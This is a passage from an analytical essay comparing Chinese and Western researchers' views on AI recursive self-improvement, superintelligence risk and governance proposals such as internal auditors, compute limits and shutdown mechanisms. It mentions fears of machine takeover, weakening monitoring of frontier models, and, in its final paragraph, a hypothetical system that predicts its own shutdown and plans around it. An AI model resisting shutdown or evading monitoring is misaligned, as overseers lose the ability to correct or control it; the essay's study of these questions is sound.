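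These expectations rest partly on the companies' internal figures. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 percent of the company's internal research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협* (정, 2026) reports that the 22 authors think AI could, within two years, take over most of the complex research projects that now take months.

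What happens after that depends on *r*, the number of times AI's research ability doubles when the total amount of research doubles. If AI does all the research and the supply of computing power stays the same, then

time for the next doubling of research = time for the last one × 2^(1 − r)

Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if below 1. 董, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, gives the paper's central estimates of *r* as about 1.2 to 1.9, so each doubling would take 13 to 46 percent less time than the one before. According to the paper, AI could be progressing ten times as fast after about a year and a half, so a year's advances would take about five weeks.

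The authors don't consider this certain. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) lists some of the obstacles they mention, including limited computing power, diminishing returns and slow training runs. At a CSET workshop in July 2025, some experts expected fully automated AI research, while others saw AI's use in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. But if the shorter forecasts are right, researchers won't have the decades that Zeng thinks safety may take.

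### Who should act

OpenAI addresses its proposal to other laboratories. Constantin points out that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respected it or what would happen to one that didn't. Pachocki goes further in his essay, hoping for voluntary slowdowns at first and then compulsory safety standards that independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

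Chan and colleagues have the most detailed plan. They want auditors inside the companies, mandatory reports on how much research AI does, a limit on how fast capabilities grow and a way to shut down dangerous experiments. They also want governments to develop verification methods before an international agreement requires them. MIRI calls for an aggressive policy response.

The Chinese scientists mostly appeal to governments and international institutions, as Zeng did in January and Xue Lan in April. Zhang Bo called in 2023 for rigorous evaluation and for supervision of AI throughout its research, development and use. Elmgren sees a similarity between this and laws in California and the European Union that require developers to set out in advance how they will test for risks. The scientists' audience differs from Altman's because he can offer to slow his own company's training, which a professor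 in Beijing cannot do.

Dong Ting of Tsinghua University disagrees with all of them about global rules. She thinks a single international framework is neither achievable nor necessary, and proposes that countries try different models of governance and learn from one another. This would work well for AI in schools or hospitals but poorly for superintelligence, because one country's failed experiment could harm everybody.

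### The sceptics

Yann LeCun, a French-American pioneer of neural networks, dismisses fears of a machine takeover. His counterparts in China include Yang Jianlei, who wrote in a party journal that AI is a mere tool, and to a lesser extent Ma. Yang and Zhang Bo both connect the danger with consciousness, but Yang is confident that machines don't have it, while Zhang worries that they might develop it. MIRI could answer both with its argument about goals.

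### Is the difference cultural?

Chinese tradition is the obvious explanation for Zeng's idea of symbiosis, and Zeng has at least taken vocabulary from it. He drew on harmony in 2018 and on the Confucian philosopher Wang Yangming in 2025. Confucian thinkers ask people to be humane (仁) and to behave as their role requires. The parties may be unequal, like parent and child, but each owes something to the other, much as people and AI do in Zeng's principles. Daoists prefer balance with nature to mastery over it, and Buddhists extend compassion to every being that can suffer.

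But the same tradition supports other conclusions just as easily. Buddhists generally teach that the self is an illusion and that clinging to it causes suffering, which is a better argument for Bengio's machine than for Zeng's. The ancient Legalists trusted strict laws and punishments more than good character, so they would probably have supported red lines. Zhao Tingyang, known abroad for reviving the classical idea of 天下 ("all under heaven") as a model of world order, thinks a machine with a self would be dangerous. Culture can't easily explain why Zeng and Zhao chose different positions.

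London-born Hinton came to the idea of maternal care without a Confucian education. Chinese scientists also borrow from abroad. Elmgren notes that Zhou Bowen presented the AI-45° Law soon after the American evaluator METR published a similar graph. The "value reflection" in Zhou's framework resembles both Constitutional AI, in which a model consults written principles, and Stuart Russell's idea that machines should remain unsure of what people want.

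Researchers' fields explain the remedies they propose better than their nationality does. Zeng works on brain-inspired AI and wants to build empathy in AI from a sense of its own body. Yao proves theorems about computation and regrets the lack of theoretical guarantees. Zhou works on language models and proposes better ways to train and test them. Pachocki oversees very large training runs and worries about whether anyone can monitor the results. Hinton and Bengio are the exception, because they shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks but recommend opposite kinds of machine.

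Personal history seems to matter less. Yao taught at American universities for almost three decades and Zhang Ya-Qin worked for Microsoft, which may have made it easier for them to sign a call organized by Americans. But Zhou, who spent 15 years at IBM, prefers to develop safety and capability together.

How closely people work with the most advanced models best explains the different dates. Pachocki can watch his company's monitoring get weaker, while few people in China see anything like Anthropic's internal figures. Working closely with these models doesn't explain who worries in the first place, since neither MIRI nor Zeng's group builds them and both have worried for years.

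The political setting probably most affects what Chinese scientists leave out, because criticizing one's own state is risky. Chinese officials also like the word "harmony". Western authors have their own incentives. Dong observes that OpenAI emphasizes alignment with human goals and Anthropic promotes constitutional AI, and that each approach suits the company's strengths.

### What evidence would tell these explanations apart

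These explanations are hard to separate because so few people are involved and their circumstances overlap. Zeng, for example, is Chinese, studies the brain and advises the government. Better evidence would have to come from larger groups or from changes over time.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Culture | Scientists in Japan, South Korea and Singapore, which have related traditions but different governments, also favor mutual duties between people and machines, whatever their field |
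| Research field | Brain-inspired researchers in Beijing and Toronto agree with each other more than with the theorists in their own city |
| Personal history | Scientists change their views after moving to another country |
| Distance from the frontier | Chinese developers expect superintelligence sooner as their models catch up, even if the official line stays the same |
| Political setting | Anonymous answers differ from public ones, or scientists' statements change soon after official ones do |

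An anonymous survey could test how much culture and research field each explain differences in opinion. Suppose 60 percent of researchers in brain-inspired AI wanted a superintelligence to have a self, compared with 20 percent of theorists, and these figures were the same in Beijing and Toronto. Field would then account for the whole 40-point gap. If the figure were instead 60 percent for both groups in Beijing and 20 percent for both in Toronto, nationality would account for the gap, and whoever ran the survey would still have to separate the effects of culture from those of politics.

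The order in which a scientist's ideas appeared would also help show whether philosophy shaped the engineering. Zeng wrote about harmony in 2018, four years before his group published its rescue experiments, which is some evidence that he didn't add the philosophy afterwards to justify the engineering. But he also says a Spielberg film helped set him on this path.

A survey comparing Chinese and Western scientists should describe what a machine does rather than use terms like "consciousness". Scientists who agree could give very different answers if those in Beijing were asked about 意识 and those in Toronto about "consciousness", because the two words may not mean quite the same thing. A more reliable question would be whether they would switch off a system that could predict its own shutdown and had started to plan around it.
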